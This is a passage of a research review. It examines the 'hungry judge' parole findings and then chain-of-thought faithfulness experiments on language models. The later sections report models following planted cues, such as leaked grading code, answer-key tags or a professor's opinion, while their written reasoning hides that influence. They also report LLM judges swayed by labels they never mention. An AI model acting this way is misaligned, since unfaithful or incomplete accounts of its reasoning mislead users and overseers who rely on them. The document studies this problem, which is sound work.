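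That arrangement would make the success rate fall within each session and recover after each break, regardless of whether the judge had eaten. But it could hardly produce a fall as large as the one in the original study. If every early case had a lawyer, every late case had none, and nothing else differed, the success rate would drop 20 points, from 35% to 15%. Danziger and colleagues reported a drop of about 60 points.

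Success rates also depend on how one counts deferrals, which are decisions to postpone a case. Danziger and colleagues counted them as refusals because the prisoner stays in prison in the meantime. Deferrals made up 48% of the rulings they counted as refusals, or 31% of all rulings, and the boards reviewed these cases about a month later on average. A judge who defers a case may be waiting for a document, so part of the fall in success rates could consist of postponements rather than refusals.

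In their reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, Danziger and colleagues added legal representation to their analysis and reported that the downward trend remained. They also said they found no systematic pattern to which prisoners had lawyers. They did not report whether adding representation made the trend smaller, and later critics noticed the omission.

### How a judge's timetable could produce the fall

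Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found the effect suspiciously large. A fall from 65% to 5% is a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice what psychologists conventionally call a large effect. Laboratory research on mental depletion had found much smaller effects. When 23 laboratories repeated one such experiment with 2,142 participants, the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

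He then showed that a consistent judge could produce much of the pattern just by choosing when to stop. Favourable rulings take longer. If a judge avoids starting a long case just before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be short ones, which are mostly refusals. The long case she put off becomes the first case of the next session.

Glöckner's simulation used a 60-minute session, cases in random order, and the original study's average times for favourable rulings and refusals. In the simulation, 36% of cases deserved a favourable ruling. With five minutes left in a session, only 12% of these would fit into the remaining time, compared with 46% of the cases that deserved a refusal. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 possible next cases.

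| What the case deserves | Cases that might come next | Fit into the last five minutes | Wait until after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable ruling | 360 | 43 | 317 |
| Refusal | 640 | 294 | 346 |
| Share favourable | 36% | 13% | 48% |

A prisoner whose case starts in the last five minutes before the break therefore has a 13% chance of success, and one whose case is left until after the break has a 48% chance. The judge decides each case as she would at any other time. Someone comparing only the success rates before and after the break would conclude that food had nearly quadrupled the prisoners' chances.

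The explanation requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues said that judges knew nothing about it in advance. Glöckner replied that a rough guess would be enough, and that a judge might base one on how thick the file is or whether a lawyer is present. When he simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops only after a case has taken her past the limit, the fall disappeared.

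A smaller fall of about 15 points reappeared when he let each ruling slightly resemble the one before it and also dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, which Danziger and colleagues had done for their main graph. A case that runs past the limit is more likely to be a favourable one, so dropping the final cases removes favourable rulings from the end. But dropping them can't be the whole explanation, because a later analysis of all 1,112 rulings still found a strong decline.

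Glöckner claimed only a partial explanation. He estimated that planning and dropped cases could account for a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points in favourable rulings. His simulated sessions began with about 45% favourable rulings, while the real ones began with 65%. He also found it hard to explain why prisoners did so well at the start of the day, since judges would rarely postpone a long case until the next morning. He could not check his account against the rulings because the people who supplied the data did not allow the study's researchers to share it.

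### A test of the depletion theory

Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, obtained the original data from Levav. They assumed that the order of cases was random and asked whether depletion could explain the judges' decisions. If refusing parole is easy and granting it is hard work, a judge who has just granted several paroles should be more depleted than one who has just refused several, and therefore less likely to grant the next request.

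The data showed the reverse. In their analysis, each further place in the queue lowered the odds of parole by about a third, which confirms the decline, but each parole already granted in that session raised the odds of another by about 43%. Danziger and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern and used it to argue that judges were not filling a daily quota of favourable rulings, but they did not mention that it also counted against their own explanation.

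Pooling data from different judges can produce this kind of misleading result. If some judges tire quickly and others slowly, a run of paroles may only show that the judge tires slowly. Daljord and colleagues therefore estimated the effects separately for each judge. One of the eight judges fitted all the predictions of depletion theory, two clearly contradicted it, and the evidence on the other five was inconclusive. Two judges showed no clear decline within sessions.

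These results count against one explanation of the decline, but leave open whether judges tire in some other way. Daljord and colleagues point out that hearing cases may be tiring whatever the ruling, and that a tired judge may rely more on first impressions. But they add that this theory could as easily predict more paroles late in a session as fewer, which makes it hard to test. Even without fatigue, favourable rulings would tend to come in groups if the boards worked through one prison at a time, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard learned, and some prisons sent stronger cases than others.

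### New rulings from the same setting

Two of the three original researchers have since studied the Israeli parole boards again with new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected 2,360 cases from 2005, 2006 and 2008. They excluded deferrals, cases the lawyers had settled in advance and several other groups, which left 804 rulings on new parole requests. Success rates fell from about 60% at the start of a session to about 30% for the cases heard latest. When the researchers controlled for the judge, the prisoner's record and other factors, each further place in the queue lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

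The fall is roughly half the size of the original one. Meier and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to the last 5% of cases, which they kept. Leaving out deferrals may also have contributed. In a project that Glöckner cites, researchers repeated other researchers' experiments and found effects that were, on average, about half as large.

Meier and colleagues also tested the earlier objections. They confirmed that prisoners heard later in a session were less likely to have a lawyer. The first three were 17 percentage points more likely to have one than those who followed, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two figures suggests that lawyers explain a difference of only about 3 points between early and late cases. The downward trend also appeared separately among prisoners with lawyers and those without. Legal representation was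 the only one of the 12 characteristics they checked that varied clearly with a prisoner's place in the queue.

If judges planned their sessions as Glöckner suggested, with long cases at the start, early cases should take longer than late ones. Meier and colleagues found no such difference. The trend also remained, though somewhat weaker, when they dropped the first three or the last three cases, where planning should matter most. Planning may have contributed to the trend in the new data, but it does not appear to be the main cause.

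The order of cases remains the weak point. Meier and colleagues cite officials who said the prison service set the order randomly at the time, and add that traffic sometimes delayed the prison vans and the lawyers. This differs from the original account, in which the order depended on when the lawyers arrived, and from what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard heard in interviews. No researcher has randomly assigned the order of cases and compared the results.

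Meier and colleagues also found that prisoners heard later were more likely to return to prison, by about 0.9 percentage points for each place in the queue, which adds to the doubt. They conclude that refusing parole makes people more likely to reoffend. Taken literally, their estimate means that for every 100 prisoners who lost parole because of their place in the queue, about 64 returned to prison who would otherwise have stayed out, give or take about 50. An effect that large is possible, but the figures would look similar if the later prisoners had been somewhat worse risks in ways that a judge could see at the hearing and the files did not record. Meier and colleagues calculate that such hidden differences would have to be more than three times as important as the recorded ones to cancel the effect of queue position on parole.

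The decline within sessions has held up in two sets of data, one of them collected partly to answer the critics. The chance of parole falls by 1.4 percentage points per place, so the eighth prisoner in a session has a chance about 10 points lower than the first. If the order was close to random, at least 10 in every 100 cases would be decided differently in eighth place than in first, which would be seriously unfair. The original fall from 65% to nearly zero is not a reliable estimate of how much fatigue or hunger sways judges. Nobody has shown that hunger causes the decline, because no study has compared judges who ate during a break with judges who only rested.

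### Bail hearings, football results and the weather

Torres and Williams (2022), in *Tired Judges?*, looked for fatigue in 284 bail hearings observed in two New Jersey jurisdictions before the state reformed its bail system. They measured fatigue by the order of the cases and the length of the session, so their conclusions also depend on serious cases not having clustered early or late. Both of the judges they studied changed the amounts of bail they set as the session went on, and one engaged less with defendants. Two judges are too few to show how common this is. But observers in the courtroom could record how a judge behaved before ruling, which parole files don't show.

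Asylum judges have shown a different pattern. According to Meier and colleagues, Plonsky and colleagues (2019) found that judges who decided up to five asylum cases a day were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that asylum judges tended to alternate between granting and denying asylum. They interpreted this as the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that after a run of the same result the opposite is due. The Israeli judges instead tended to repeat their previous ruling. If fatigue simply made judges refuse more, asylum applicants should also do worse later in the day. But asylum judges hear far fewer cases, so they may never get as tired.

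A second group of studies uses events outside the courtroom. Meier and colleagues summarise several of them:

- Eren and Mocan (2018) found that judges ruled more harshly after their college football team lost. This supports a causal claim if the result of a game has no connection with which defendants come to court afterwards.
- Heyes and Saberian (2019) found that judges were less lenient on hot days. Here one has to assume that heat affects the judge and does not change which cases go ahead or how applicants and lawyers perform. The result is disputed, and Spamann has published a critical re-analysis.
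- Cho, Barnes and Guarana (2017) found harsher rulings when judges were short of sleep because the clocks had changed. The cases just after the change must resemble those on ordinary days.
- Chen and Philippe (2018) found more leniency towards defendants on their birthdays, which requires that courts don't schedule birthday hearings differently.

The assumption about football is the easiest to accept, since a court's list of cases can hardly affect a game. The assumption about heat is harder to accept because everyone in the building feels the heat, not only the judge. An applicant who gives confused evidence in a hot room may lose for a reason the law allows a judge to consider, even though the heat caused the confusion.

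These studies also share a statistical problem. Anyone with a large database of rulings can test whether they vary with the weather, sports results, birthdays, initials and many other things. If none of 20 such factors mattered, one would on average still pass the usual test of statistical significance, and journals are more likely to publish that result than the other 19. A surprising effect therefore needs confirmation in records that the first researchers did not use. The parole study has received an unusual amount of scrutiny. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) nevertheless concluded in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, a review of experiments as well as field studies, that several extralegal factors do influence judges.

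### Why silence about hunger is weak evidence of concealment

Court records, like between-group experiments, can be used to estimate the average influence of the order of cases, but not to identify which decisions it affected. Most of these studies also don't examine the judges' reasons. Danziger and colleagues counted the words in the verdicts but did not report their wording, whereas the experiments on the war crimes appeal recorded both the decisions and the reasons.

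The verdicts would probably not have revealed the effect of case order, since judges don't write that they refused parole because it was nearly lunchtime. This omission is not a sign of dishonesty. When Danziger and colleagues surveyed judges, criminologists and social workers from the parole boards, none of the groups knew that the order of cases affected the rulings. The prisoners' lawyers didn't know either, although they had good reason to look for an advantage.

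Suppose one judge reads in the file that the prisoner is her neighbour's cousin, and another judge is hungry. Each rules differently as a result, and neither says so. The first judge knows about the connection and knows it shouldn't matter. She may be wrong about whether it swayed her, but she could have told the parties and let them object. The second judge may know she is hungry, but nothing connects her hunger with this prisoner. The effect can be seen only by listing hundreds of her rulings in the order she made them. The first judge's silence is therefore some evidence of concealment, but the second judge's is hardly any.

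Studies of accuracy often ignore this difference. In *Man and Machine*, for example, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) class both fatigue and a defendant's demeanour as noise that can distort a judge's predictions. That makes sense if the question is how well judges predict who will reoffend. For a study of stated grounds, the two differ because a judge can see a defendant's demeanour and describe it in her reasons, but may not notice that fatigue is affecting her.

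A hungry judge's stated reasons may be accurate but incomplete. Daljord and colleagues describe a parole ruling as a comparison between the strength of the case and a threshold, which fatigue can move. Suppose a prisoner has a good rehabilitation plan but two earlier prison terms. If the judge hears his case at nine in the morning, she finds the plan sufficient and releases him. If she hears it at noon, she requires more, and writes that his record is too serious. His record did count against him, as it would have in the morning, but the ruling omits that her standard had risen, which she may not know.

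Asking judges for fuller reasons would do little to reduce an influence of this kind. A court that suspects one can instead change its timetable, which does not require judges to recognise that they are tired. Meier and colleagues suggest compulsory breaks, and report that a body within the courts administration now sets the order of parole cases in Israel.

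## Experiments that plant a cue in a language model's prompt

Researchers couldn't tell from the parole records which prisoners were denied parole because of their place in the queue. With a language model, they can use the paired design to find the individual decisions that a planted cue changed and read the reasoning the model gave for each one.

### One item, step by step

*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to write more faithful reasoning, includes a number-sequence problem whose correct answer is 1. The experiment on this item runs as follows:

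1. Each of seven models answers the plain question. All of them answer 1.
2. Each model answers again, this time with a cue in the prompt that favours 0.
3. The researchers compare the two answers. All seven models switch to 0, so each counts as swayed. A model that stayed with 1, or moved to some third number, would drop out at this step.
4. The researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. Most of the models produce an explanation of why 0 comes next and leave the cue out. Two mention it, and one of these writes that the next number should be 0 "to match the provided answer".

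In another item, the correct answer is 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, or 0.234375, and the cue points to 0.24609375. One model writes out the right multiplication and then gives the result as 0.24609375. A reader who checked the arithmetic would find the mistake but could not tell from the text that the wrong number came from the prompt.

Many later studies borrow their cues from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used six. Three are somebody's opinion about the answer, a claim that the model itself chose a particular option earlier, and a visual pattern, such as a black square beside the favoured option. The other three are a tag that appears to contain the answer key, what looks like leaked grading code, and a statement that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer.

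The fourth step takes judgment, and the language models that do the scoring can disagree. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication of Chen and colleagues' experiments, includes an example. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had to choose what a doctor should do when an 87-year-old woman of sound mind refuses the insulin she needs to live. The planted grading code pointed to option B, asking a court to appoint a guardian. R1 reasoned that a competent patient may refuse treatment and that option C, offering the insulin and letting her decline it, "seems straightforward", but it answered B. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the reasoning disclosed R1's reliance on the code, while the older Claude 3 Opus judged that it did not.

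### Subtracting the changes that happen by chance

A model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the cue, and some of those changes will match the cued option by chance. In these cases there is no influence to disclose in the chain of thought. Counting these matches as swayed decisions therefore makes the influence rate too high and the disclosure rate too low.

Chen and colleagues use the answers that switch to uncued options to estimate how many switch to the cued option by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model first picks an uncued option on 400 four-option questions. When the cue is added, 100 answers switch to the cued option and 40 switch to one of the two remaining options. Those 40 switches can't be due to the cue, and they average 20 per option. If chance switches are equally likely to land on any option, about 20 of the 100 switches to the cued option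 were also due to chance, and the cue caused about 80. If 40 of the 100 chains of thought for those answers mention the cue, the disclosure rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%, rather than 40 out of 100.

In general, if p is the share of answers that move to the cued option, q the share that move to another new option, and n the number of options:

corrected disclosure rate = raw disclosure rate ÷ (1 − q ÷ ((n − 2) × p))

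In the example, p is 0.25, q is 0.1 and n is 4, so the raw rate of 40% is divided by 0.8. The correction works only if chance changes are spread evenly across the other options. They won't be if two options were already likely without the cue, or if the cue points to the correct answer, because a model answering a second time is more likely to switch to the correct answer than to any other.

### From 7% to 75%

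The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment, they showed the models worked examples in which the correct option always came in the same position. The models then often chose that position for a new question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the planted biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and that the chains of thought never mentioned the ordering.

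These were ordinary chatbots asked to think step by step. Developers later began to train reasoning models, which learn to produce long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared the two kinds. When a line about a Stanford professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the DeepSeek model without this training. Across seven types of cue, the reasoning models also described the influence of cues much more reliably than the other non-reasoning models, such as GPT-4o. Chua and Evans found some evidence that reward models, which score a model's responses during training, make the responses less faithful.

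Chen and colleagues reported less encouraging results for the same generation of models, with disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A model can also learn to use a cue without learning to report it. When they used reinforcement learning to teach a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned the hints it exploited less than 2% of the time, according to Young's summary.

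DeepSeek-R1 had a disclosure rate of 59% in one study and 39% in another, and Young later measured 74.8%. He suggests his figure was higher because his cues were more explicit, his scoring was more generous, and the company serving the model may have updated it. The 2026 replication couldn't reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for R1 either. R1 looked far more faithful than they had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 did the scoring, but the result came close to theirs when Claude 3 Opus did. A disclosure rate from a single study with one set of cues and one scoring model is therefore weak evidence about the model in general.

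### Twelve open-weight models

Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. Young put 498 multiple-choice questions, covering 57 academic subjects and graduate-level science, to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. The five text cues swayed 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed the cue in their chain of thought for 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The other 3,115 were about 10% of all runs with those cues.

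Young doesn't multiply the two rates for each model, but his text gives the influence rates needed to do so for eight of them. The last column is approximate because the influence rates seem to include the sixth cue, which only reordered the options.

| Model | Influence rate | Disclosure rate | Hidden influence (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 56.3% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% | 14% |
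| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | 14% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3% | 56.9% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | 10% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 24.9% | 60.9% | 10% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 34.0% | 81.0% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | 5% |

Seed-1.6-Flash has by far the lowest disclosure rate, but Qwen3.5-27B has about as much hidden influence because cues sway it twice as often. DeepSeek-R1 has a fairly high disclosure rate but no less hidden influence than Nemotron, which discloses cues less often but is also swayed by them less often.

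Young does not correct for answers that changed by chance, but this seems to matter little. Reordering the options moved the answer to the favoured option in only 186 of 5,976 runs. Even if all 186 changes were due to chance, the rate would be only 3%, compared with about 34% for the other five cues.

Disclosure varied widely with the type of cue. When the prompt claimed that the model had given the favoured answer in an earlier conversation, the chain of thought disclosed this in only 35.5% of swayed answers. The figure was 53.9% for the professor's opinion, 69.9% for the answer-key tag, 77.7% for the grading system and 79.4% for the unauthorised access. Young describes this as a difference between social pressure and rule-breaking. A defendant's likeability is more like the professor's opinion than a stolen answer key, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how often a model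 would disclose its influence.

The professor cue is also the one most affected by the choice of scoring method. Young's other method, which counts phrases such as "the professor believes" as disclosure, gave a rate of 97.3%, 43 percentage points higher than his main test. Most of the chains of thought evidently mentioned the professor, but in many of them the argument did not appear to depend on him.

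Larger models were not noticeably more faithful. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are the same size, but their disclosure rates are 25 points apart.

### Cues in emails and search results

Outside experiments, a prompt rarely contains the answer to the question. It is more likely to include an email or a browsing history that shows what the user would like to hear. Gema and colleagues tested that situation. In one scenario, a county board is about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. Other scenarios involve different preferences, such as whether the user tends to trust or doubt experts.

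The researchers either stated the preference in a short summary or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails, chat messages or personal notes. They put this text, with identical wording, either in the user's message or in a tool return, which is the text a model gets back when it uses another program, for example to search a mailbox.

All 15 models more often stated a decision to tailor the answer when the preference was explicit than when they had to infer it. They also did so more often when the preference came in the user's message than in a tool return, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. Hidden influence was higher for tool returns in every model, by 3 to 21 points.

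The models could generally understand the raw material. In a separate reading test, 11 of them identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time. Disclosure still differed by an estimated 13 or 14 points between explicit and implicit cues that the models had rated as equally clear.

Some of the apparent hidden influence may be coincidence. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match the user half the time. The actual match rate was between 43% and 58%. Dropping the scenarios in which the model took a firm position without any cue reduces this problem but may not remove it. If tool returns influence models less, more of the matching answers there will be coincidences, with no influence to disclose, which could explain part of the difference.

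The result matters for legal work because a model would usually learn about the parties from documents. It would infer that the defendant is likeable from letters and witness statements, without being told so directly, and the models disclosed least under these conditions.

Reading the chain of thought also helped little in detecting the tailoring. Gema and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to score transcripts for signs of it. The scores would rank a transcript with tailoring above one without it about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the chain of thought added at most 2 percentage points, and the researchers detected no benefit for tool returns.

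### Models that choose between two texts

Developers often use language models to evaluate other models' output. This is closer to a judge's work than answering an exam question is, since the model decides between two competing texts and gives a reason. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of responses with labels attached, for example dating one response to 1950 and the other to 2025. They then swapped the labels and asked again. The texts stayed the same, so a model that considered only their quality would choose the same one both times.

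Swapping the dates on pairs of creative writing shifted Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first text by 71 percentage points, yet the dates never appeared in its reasons. GPT-4o's rate shifted by 16 points on creative writing and 30 points on answers to factual questions, again with no reference to the dates. For the factual answers, the dates appeared in 46% of Gemma-3-27B's reasons and 57% of Qwen3-235B's, although both models' rates still shifted by more than 30 points. Their rates shifted almost as much on creative writing, but there the dates appeared in none of Gemma's reasons and only 5% of Qwen's.

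Preferring a recent answer to a factual question is reasonable, since an older one may be out of date, but preferring a recent short story is harder to defend. Labels about an author's education also had strong effects, and the models rarely mentioned those either.

Marioriyad and colleagues count mentions across all decisions, including those the labels didn't sway, so their figures are disclosure rates only where they are zero. The models are now old. They also had to give their choice first and then a short reason, which is the order the realists attributed to judges.

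### Cues that favour the right answer

Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested both right and wrong cues in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, such as working out the order of five birds on a branch, and added a developer's note claiming that the correct answer was A. The note was wrong for 299 puzzles and right for the other 146. The chain of thought mentioned the note in 283 of the puzzles where it was wrong (94.6%) and in only two where it was right (1.4%).

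These percentages also count every answer, whether or not the note changed it, so they are not disclosure rates. R1 had solved all but one of the puzzles without a note, so a note favouring the right answer had almost no influence to disclose. The harmful notes moved R1 from the correct answer to A in 31 puzzles, and it mentioned the note in 30 of them, which gives an influence rate of about 10% and a disclosure rate of 97%. In one of these puzzles, R1 correctly worked out that the bird was the raven, observed that the developer's note contradicted this, and gave the note's answer with a caveat.

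The helpful notes seem to have affected how R1 worked. Without a note, it rechecked its reasoning or looked for another solution in about 62% of the puzzles. The share fell to 45% when the note was right and rose to 99.7% when the note was wrong. If R1 checked less because it had been given the answer, it used the note, even though it would have reached the same answer without it. Neither the influence rate nor the disclosure rate measures this kind of influence.

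The 2026 replication gives better evidence on correct cues, because it used them only on questions that a model had first got wrong. All 30 models it tested disclosed correct cues less often than incorrect ones, with a median difference of 34 points. Some models would have found the right answer on a second attempt without a cue, so the replication asked the model each question five times without one and dropped those it ever answered correctly, about 41%. The median difference fell to 19 points, but all 30 models still disclosed correct cues less often. The samples were small, with as few as 11 questions per model in one of the two question sets.

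When a cue points to the correct answer, a model may find a good argument for that answer and have no need to cite the cue. The Chinese judges who apparently followed a precedent without mentioning it could likewise have found other arguments for their decisions. An incorrect cue conflicts with the model's own working, and that conflict is hard to explain away without mentioning the cue.

### Does an omission make the reasoning unfaithful?

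Researchers disagree about what an omitted cue proves. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought explains an answer only if it meets four requirements. Its steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They don't expect it to record every internal operation, but a cue that reversed the answer is a critical cause, so omitting it breaks the third requirement and often the first two.

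In some examples, the model's explanation misdescribes how it got its answer rather than just leaving something out, so a longer explanation wouldn't correct the error. In one, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the suggestion that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of two such numbers. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying digits from one column to the next.

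Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought. They estimate that about 22% depend on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's reasoning, including three of the 13 papers on law and finance.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that when a chain of thought omits a planted cue, this may show only that the text is incomplete. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, they say, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to be selective. They ran the usual planted-cue test on three small models and, like others, found that at least 80% of the answers changed by the cue came with a chain of thought that didn't mention it. They then applied other tests to the chains of thought that had failed this one.

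The first test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and asks the model to answer again. If the answer changes, the chain of thought had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of the failed cases in many settings, and in 60% in the most favourable one.

The second test trains the model to unlearn one reasoning step, then has it answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, the step corresponded to something the model relied on. For one of the three models, at least half of the failed chains of thought in every set of questions contained such a step. The test works only where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, so it excludes the cases where the written reasoning mattered most.

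In the third, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses to each question and kept those that followed the cue. They then calculated the chance that at least one response in a given number of attempts would mention it. If c of the n responses mention the cue, the chance in k attempts is one minus the chance of drawing k responses that all omit it:

chance of at least one mention = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

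C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from n. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the chance reached nearly 90% in 16 attempts for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. More attempts made little difference for the answer-key tags and black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness about the professor is incompleteness.

This last argument is weak. If 5 of 50 responses mention the cue, the chance of finding at least one mention is 10% when one response is drawn from the 50 and 87% when 16 are drawn. Any model that sometimes mentions a cue will score well given enough attempts, but a person who receives a decision reads only one set of reasons.

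The other tests do show that many of these texts affect the answer. Zaman and Srivastava also used a statistical method to separate the part of the cue's effect that passes through the chain of thought from the part that bypasses it. Some of the effect passed through the text even when the text never mentioned the cue. In those cases, the cue changed the argument, which in turn changed the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly proposes that most statements in a chain of thought appear because they help produce the answer. Mentioning the cue may not help, so the model leaves it out.

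How much a model's written reasoning affects its answer depends on the difficulty of the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into a correct chain of thought and made the model continue from there. On school mathematics, Gemma-2-9B ended with a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, because it mostly ignored the altered step. It was wrong 22.3% of the time on general knowledge questions and 40.9% of the time on a set of harder reasoning problems. Written reasoning should therefore also affect the answer in a hard legal case, although that is not a safe inference from a small model and exam questions.

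The two sides are partly answering different questions. A chain of thought can contribute to the answer and still omit the factor that decided it, just as a judge can be persuaded by her own argument about causation without knowing that sympathy made it persuasive. Zaman and Srivastava are right that such a text isn't a sham, but a losing party can't tell from it whether the defendant's charm affected the result. For measuring hidden influence, then, an incomplete text counts the same as an unfaithful one. Barez and colleagues reply that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount of it is still dangerous.

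### Making models mention their cues

Zaman and Srivastava also worry that developers will train models to mention cues rather than to reflect what influenced them. An experiment by Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, shows that models can do the first without the second. With an ordinary prompt, 11 models mentioned 20.7% of the planted cues, counting every trial whether or not the cue had swayed the answer. Telling them that their reasoning was being monitored raised this only to 21.8%, a difference that chance could explain. When Mehta told them to look for and report hints, they mentioned every one. But in a separate test with this instruction, they also reported hints in 68.2% of the prompts that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 points. They also followed the misleading hints more often.

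Gema and colleagues had mixed results with a milder instruction, which asked models to attribute information to its source and say how it had shaped the answer. The instruction narrowed the difference in hidden influence between tool returns and user messages in seven of the 15 models. But in four of those seven, this was mostly because hidden influence rose in user messages rather than fell in tool returns.

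Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, designed a training method that penalises false claims as well as omissions. A model answers a question that contains a cue. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue, and the reasoning earns a reward if the prediction is correct. Reasoning that left out the cue's influence, or claimed an influence the cue didn't have, would mislead the second model.

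The score is the square root of the product of two shares: the share of swayed answers that the second model identifies as swayed, and the share of unswayed answers that it identifies as unswayed. A model that labeled every answer as swayed would get 100% on the first and zero on the second, and so zero overall. The training raised this score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The improvement did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer instead of for one.

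The method rewards a model for disclosing the cue's influence, not for resisting it. Hase and Potts point out that a trained model may defer to the Stanford professor as much as before. The training could therefore raise the disclosure rate without lowering the influence rate, whereas making judges write their reasons first seems to lower the influence without making judges disclose it more often.

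### The newest models

Anthropic has written in several system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, that tests of this kind no longer work on its Claude models. It said this was because the models had largely stopped acting on planted hints. It described Claude Opus 4 as using them "in some settings essentially not at all". If so, the influence rate would be close to zero, and the disclosure rate would hardly matter.

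The 2026 replication disputes this. All ten Claude models it tested still followed hints, although the newer ones did so less than those in Chen and colleagues' study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never gave in to a user's mistaken opinion, but it followed a black square beside a wrong option on 24% of the questions and followed leaked grading code far more often. The replication calls Anthropic's statement a mistake that the company will probably correct.

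OpenAI's models have become worse at disclosing the hints they follow. GPT-5 disclosed them fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely mention the incorrect hints they follow, and they follow such hints more than most of the other models in the replication.

This comparison has a serious limitation, because OpenAI, Google and, for its latest models, Anthropic release only a summary of the chain of thought. The summary may leave out a hint that the original mentioned. Outside researchers can still measure how often a cue changes these models' answers, but only the developers can now check how often the full chain of thought discloses it. In addition, an automated research system did much of the work for the replication, and its supervisor was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

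## Biases nobody planted in language models' decisions

Most planted cues contain an explicit recommendation, so a model can disclose the cue by repeating it. The extralegal factors that sway judges are rarely that explicit. The war crimes file contained no instruction to acquit Horvat because he felt remorse, so if his remorse helped him, the preference came from the judges.

A language model can likewise pick up a preference for one kind of applicant or defendant during training. A prompt that tests for this contains a name or a religion, but no recommendation that the model could quote in its chain of thought. Such tests therefore resemble the experiments on judges more closely than tests with planted cues do. They are also harder to run, because the researcher first has to find the preference.

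### The same question asked both ways

One preference that nobody plants is a leaning towards the answer "yes" or "no". Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for it by asking models to compare two things, then asking again with the two swapped. For example, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether the novel *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, and separately whether *House of Leaves* is longer, so one answer has to be yes and the other no.

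The model mostly answered yes both when asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves* and when asked the reverse. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages each time, but its page count for *The Great Hunt* changed. Seven of ten answers gave that book 800 pages or more when the question was whether it is longer, and all ten gave it about 600 when the question was reversed. Each yes follows from the page counts given with it, so a reader who saw only one answer would have no reason to suspect that the model also answers yes to the reverse question.

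Models can also keep the facts the same but change the standard they apply to them. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. For the reversed question, the correct answer is yes, but it answered no in 126 of 200 responses, often on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The Chinese judges who stretched or narrowed a legal concept to fit a result did something similar.

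The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type, such as which of two books is longer, leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one where that leaning gives the wrong answer.

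| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
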